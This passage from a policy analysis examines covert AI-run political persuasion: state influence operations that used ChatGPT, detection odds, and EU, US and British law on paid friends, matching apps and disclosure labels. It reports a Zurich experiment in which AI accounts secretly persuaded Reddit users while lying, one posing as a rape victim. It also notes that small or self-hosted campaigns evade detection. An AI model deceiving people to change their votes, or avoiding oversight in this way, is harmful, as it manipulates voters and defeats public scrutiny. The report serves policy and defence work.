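| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy (June 2026) | 1 | None reported |
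| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | 3 | Possible representatives at conferences |
| Russian research centre in Latin America (October 2026) | 5 | Hired researchers; claimed to have told schools to hold events |
| Iranian articles under false names (October 2026) | 4 | None reported |

The claim about schools comes closest to an orchestrated encounter. The Russian operators wrote that they had posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, using a fake email address, and had told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted. But OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for things they hadn't done, and press coverage of the instruction doesn't show that any school obeyed it.

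These ratings measure reach, and none of the reports measured whether anyone changed their mind. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. None of the operations in the table involved an AI choosing two people and arranging for them to meet.

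Covert AI persuasion has apparently worked outside a laboratory at least once. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's real users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. But people on that forum ask for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

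### When missing evidence counts

An empty search is informative only if it would probably have found something. If p is the chance, before the search, that a campaign exists, and q is the chance that the search would find it, then finding nothing changes the first chance to:

**p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)**

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a campaign is under way, and a search finds nothing. If the search would detect a real campaign nine times in ten, that probability falls to about 2%. If it would detect one only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 18%.

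The searches so far for orchestrated encounters are closer to the second case. Tadepalli deliberately left out AI systems that steer people through a platform's recommendations, as a matching app would. AI companies mainly see how people use the companies' own models. When ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI found signs that the campaign went ahead without it. Olejnik (2026) writes in *Weaponising AI* that models running on an organiser's own computers are harder to detect. Olejnik knew of no government agency or platform that systematically identified large AI influence operations.

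Detection also depends partly on luck. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create propaganda. If they had written those reports themselves, OpenAI might have seen much less of the operation.

Larger campaigns are more likely to be exposed. The secret dinners that would reach 44,000 people need about 400 briefed guests working full time for eight weeks, and would change about 70 votes. If each guest has an independent 1% chance of going to a journalist or an official, the chance that at least one does is 98%. If each guest's chance is 0.1%, because most see nothing odd about the work, the chance of exposure is 33%. An organiser who sends four people to meet four councillors has only a 4% chance of exposure at the 1% rate, and could have a 19% chance of changing at least one councillor's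 vote. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence against large secret campaigns, but almost no evidence against small ones.

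## Which laws apply and what regulators could add

Whether a hidden campaign is legal depends on where it runs. Suppose a group wants voters to approve a housing scheme in a local referendum. It uses an AI agent to hire 100 people, each of whom befriends a few undecided voters, meets them every week and praises the scheme when the conversation allows. The hired friends do not know who is paying them, and the voters do not know that their new friends are paid. As the law stands in December 2026, this group would probably break EU rules on political advertising and personal data. In the United States and Britain, it could lawfully do much the same thing as long as it had no foreign backing and followed the rules on campaign spending.

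### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some uses of AI outright. One prohibition, in Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
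- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The group clearly uses an AI system, but it is arguable whether the system deploys a deceptive technique, because the AI only picks the voter and writes the briefing, and a person pretends to be the voter's friend. The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, but they describe it as open about its aims, and a paid friend is not open about theirs. A small average effect would not necessarily exempt the group either, since aiming to distort people's decisions is enough.

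The biggest obstacle to applying the ban on manipulation is the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but not a changed vote. Wider harm to society can add to the listed harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about political profiling, which could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. The case for significant harm would be stronger if a hired friend dropped a lonely voter after polling day and the voter became seriously depressed. The Act's separate ban on exploiting age, disability or social and economic hardship does not cover loneliness, but the guidelines accept that exploiting loneliness may be manipulation.

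The manipulation ban therefore probably doesn't cover this campaign. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. So a court could still decide that corrupting a referendum is significant harm. The guidelines give little help with that question, and the European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises them for lacking concrete examples about elections.

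### Disclosure duties and a delay

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI. In the example, this protects the hired friends, who exchange messages with the agent, but not the voters, who talk only to other people. If the agent texted a voter a dinner invitation, the duty would cover the voter too, but the message would still not have to reveal who was behind the dinner or why.

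The Act also classes AI intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Recital 62* exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for campaign logistics. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a chatbot that urges voters to support a candidate as high-risk, but not software that manages campaign staff and volunteers or drafts messages for a party to review and deliver. Although its whole purpose is to change votes, an agent that hires friends and writes their briefings would probably be exempt too, because it closely resembles that software.

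The rules cover a matching app more easily, because its users see the people it suggests. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* identifies two tests in the Commission's draft guidelines, an intention to influence voting and direct exposure to the output. An app whose owner designed it to steer supporters of the scheme towards undecided voters would seem to meet both. The draft excludes general recommendation systems that happen to affect political opinions, so a regulator would have to prove what the owner intended. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

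The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them by 16 months (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). COBALT stresses in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI kept its original date. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, adds in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time for marking AI-generated content does not apply to this disclosure duty.

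| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: telling people they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk election systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Political advertising regulation, in full | 10 October 2025 |
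| Digital Services Act: data access for vetted researchers | 29 October 2025 |

Even after December 2027, a high-risk system that was already in use will generally stay outside those duties until its design changes significantly.

### Paid opinions, voter files and large platforms

The EU's political advertising regulation is a better fit. It applies offline as well as online, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting political advertising*, and requires advertisements to show who paid for them. Its recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, cover messages designed to influence a vote, however they are spread. They exempt opinions that people express in a personal capacity, but not opinions that a third party pays them to express. The Commission's *Draft guidance on political advertising* (2025) counts benefits such as travel, accommodation or entry to an event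 as payment, so a free dinner in exchange for praising the scheme could count too. The Commission published the final guidance two days before the rules took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

On this reading, a hired friend's praise for the housing scheme is an unlabelled political advertisement. The group could reply that the regulation is about labels and public notices, which make little sense for a remark over dinner. Under the recitals, an opinion is also more likely to be personal if the speaker is not addressing an indefinite number of people. But the payment should outweigh that, because the recitals also say that someone paid specifically to express an opinion is not speaking in a personal capacity.

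The regulation would still not cover several versions of the campaign. Unpaid volunteers can say what they like. A friend paid only to be good company for the first five months may not be advertising anything until the scheme comes up. The regulation covers local decisions only if they apply generally, so it may not cover a dispute about a single building permit. It is stricter on sponsors from outside the EU, to whom nobody may sell political advertising services in the three months before an election or referendum.

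The group may be easier to prosecute for its files than for its conversations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives special protection to data about political opinions. The group would usually need explicit consent to keep notes on what each voter thinks, although some national laws let political parties hold such data with safeguards. An organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. The GDPR also forbids using data in unexpected or misleading ways, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. An authority that found the files would not need to show that anybody's vote had changed.

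The Digital Services Act does less here because its rules on election risks apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and open some data to vetted researchers. The Commission's election guidelines on EUR-Lex mention disinformation and foreign manipulation among those risks. Facebook would have to consider a repeat of the Houston rallies, but a dinner app or a hiring marketplace is likely to fall far below the threshold. RentAHuman, for example, advertises fewer than 800,000 profiles worldwide.

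### The United States

Federal campaign finance law does not cover a local referendum, though most states make groups report substantial spending on ballot measures. If the hired friends promoted a candidate for Congress instead, the group would have to report its spending once it had spent more than $250 in a year on openly urging people to vote for that candidate. Anyone could look up that report, but the group would not have to tell the voter at the dinner table about the spending. Federal law requires a spoken or printed disclaimer only on public communications, such as television advertisements, mass mailings and phone banks, and the Federal Election Commission said in a 2024 advisory opinion that door-to-door canvassing is not a public communication.

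Foreign nationals may not spend money on American candidate elections at any level. The Federal Election Commission has interpreted this ban as not covering ballot measures, so some states have passed their own bans on foreign spending on them. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence the public on national policy for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, and hired friends who didn't know whom they worked for could hardly have broken the law wilfully. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

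Since 2019 California has prohibited anyone from using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires an operator to disclose the AI if a reasonable person might take it for human. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. None of these laws covers a person hired by software to act as someone's friend, or requires a companion chatbot identified as an AI to disclose a political sponsor.

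New American rules would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, partly because getting one meant giving up their anonymity. Neither case involved a hidden employer. *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999) is closer because it involved people collecting signatures for ballot measures, some of them paid. The court rejected Colorado's rule that they wear name badges because the badges identified them while they were talking to strangers. But in *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements for groups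 that pay for election advertisements. Courts are therefore much more likely to uphold a duty to report spending to an agency than a duty to announce the sponsor during a conversation.

### Britain

The foreign interference offence in Britain's National Security Act 2023 fits orchestrated encounters unusually well. It covers misrepresentation, including about a person's identity or purpose, that is meant to interfere with how people take part in an election or referendum, and it carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. A paid friend who pretends to have no agenda is misrepresenting their purpose. But the offence requires a link to a foreign power, and people are not guilty if they neither knew nor should have known of the link. If a foreign government ran the housing campaign through an AI agent, the officials in charge would be committing the offence, though the 100 friends would probably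 be innocent.

A domestic group would not commit this offence. The Representation of the People Act 1983 does make it illegal to pay canvassers to promote a candidate's election, but it is debatable whether befriending someone counts as canvassing, and the rule does not apply to a referendum on housing.

### What AI labels do

Many of these laws rely on disclosure, which may not make messages less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The text carried a label naming an expert AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly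 change that effect, although 92% of participants believed the label. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

This matches what Chen and colleagues found with a chatbot. But Gallegos and colleagues chose topics that were not very divisive, and both of their labels mentioned expertise, which may have reassured readers. They collected the data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

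A label that names the sponsor tells voters whose interests a message serves, which "An AI wrote this" does not. It might read, "A property developer is paying me to have dinner with you." No experiment has tested that sentence, and the nearest evidence is mixed. An openly persuasive purpose made people slightly less willing to talk to a campaign but did not stop a chatbot from changing people's minds. Sponsor disclosure would probably weaken a paid friendship more than an argument, because few people would agree to be befriended by someone who was paid to do it.

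Even if a label doesn't make an encounter less persuasive, it lets people decline and rival campaigns respond. Requiring labels also helps investigators, because it is much easier to prove that a label was missing than that someone's opinion changed.

### Telling targets and hired participants who is paying

The most direct reform would require anyone paid to discuss politics with a particular person to disclose the payment and name the sponsor. It would cover briefed or hired persuaders and paid long-term friends, but not dinner guests who have no instructions. A silent scene on a railway platform has no natural moment for disclosure. Breaches would usually be discovered only if a hired friend talked or a payment record surfaced. Most canvassers already name their campaign, so a rule limited to paid work would change little for them. Extending it to volunteers would make party members hesitate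 to chat to a neighbour. In the United States, the badge case suggests that courts might reject even the narrow version.

Requiring disclosure to the hired participants would be cheaper and probably more useful. A marketplace could require anyone offering work that involves meeting people to name the client and disclose whether the aim is political and whether an AI is giving the instructions. Honest campaigns already tell their canvassers these things. Some people would refuse the job, and those who accepted could later identify the client. If each of the 100 hired friends independently has a 1% chance of reporting the campaign, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If knowing the client tripled each person's chance, it would be 95%, though the tripling is an assumption. A dishonest organiser could name a false client, but every job offer would then be evidence of the lie.

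### Checks on marketplaces and matching services

Regulators could make it harder to hire under a false name by requiring marketplaces to verify the person or company behind any AI agent that hires people. This would affect both staged scenes and hired friends. Investigators could detect a careless marketplace by opening test accounts under invented identities. Software already posts many ordinary errands on RentAHuman, so the check would also apply to many jobs that have nothing to do with politics. Limiting it to jobs that involve approaching or befriending a particular person would exempt errands such as photographing a shopfront. Small protest groups may have good reason to fear giving their names, so the marketplace should keep the record private unless an authority has legal grounds to see it. An organiser could still avoid being identified by hiring through a real company set up as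 a front, or by paying cash.

An audit duty for matching services would cover how they choose who meets whom, which none of the other disclosure rules covers. Test accounts could reveal a breach. A large app could bear the cost, but a volunteer group that arranges 50 dinners a year could not afford an auditor. Audits would also raise a privacy problem, because auditors need to know who is undecided to find out whether an app treats undecided voters differently, and most friendship apps have no reason to ask. Auditing a service only when there are specific grounds for suspicion, using invented profiles where possible, would be better than making every service collect its users' political views.

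### Banning hidden aims and limiting spending

Lawmakers could prohibit companion chatbots and matching services from pursuing political aims that they hide from users. The ban would cover sustained relationships with an AI and skewed introductions between people, but not a person hired directly to befriend someone. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks what the user thought of a televised debate and then casts doubt on one candidate. A company could still offer a partisan chatbot or a dating app for socialists if it told users about the political aim.

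Such a ban would burden lawful organisers very little, but breaches would be hard to prove. A chatbot can favour one side because of its training data without anyone intending it, so investigators would need internal instructions, contracts or a witness to show intent. They would also have to decide whether encouraging people to vote, or to recycle, is a political aim. Burtell and Woodside warn that keeping persuasive AI from companies could shift power to governments and criminals, who would ignore a ban. They consider prohibition, identifying AI agents, making AI truthful and legal remedies, and conclude that none would be completely effective.

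Spending limits would cover every kind of encounter, since all of them take paid time. Britain already limits election spending, but the US Supreme Court has held since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the First Amendment protects independent spending on American elections. Payment records would reveal a breach if anyone found them, but a hidden organiser would not report its spending. A $100,000 cap would also stop far more honest persuasion than hidden persuasion. On the central estimates, that sum gains about 110 votes in a referendum through 4,000 open doorstep conversations, but only about 8 through paid friendships.

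### Weighing liberty and delay against the likely effect

Civil libertarians can object that politics has always depended on people arranging to meet one another. A union organiser who takes a doubtful colleague for a drink, or a church that seats newcomers beside its friendliest members, is organising an encounter to change someone's mind. A broad law would give officials a reason to ask who arranged such meetings. Anonymity also protects people with unpopular views, as in the case of McIntyre's leaflets.

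The small estimated effect strengthens this objection. If a new rule prevented one in ten of open canvassers' conversations, the central referendum campaign would lose about 550 of its 5,500 votes. Across the same electorate, a secret dinner campaign might change roughly 70 votes, and paid friendships might change 385. Any rule that noticeably discourages ordinary canvassing would therefore suppress political persuasion more than it prevented manipulation.

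A voter who discovers that a friend of six months was being paid for the friendship has been wronged, even if the voter never changed sides. The risk is also greater for a small council than for a large electorate, which calls for rules about officials, such as a duty to report paid attempts to influence them, including social ones. These rules would not apply to conversations between ordinary citizens.

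There is also a good case for delaying most new rules. Nobody has documented an AI-run campaign of this kind, several of the EU's rules have applied for little more than a year, and the Commission has not settled what counts as a high-risk election system. A law written now might be designed for a marketplace that no longer exists in three years. But the duty to tell hired participants who the client is, and to keep a verified record of that client, should not wait, because regulators cannot recover records that nobody kept. Audits of matching services and a ban on hidden aims could follow if a real case appeared, or if a field experiment found effects well above the present estimates. Spending limits designed for orchestrated encounters are hard to justify on any of the current figures.
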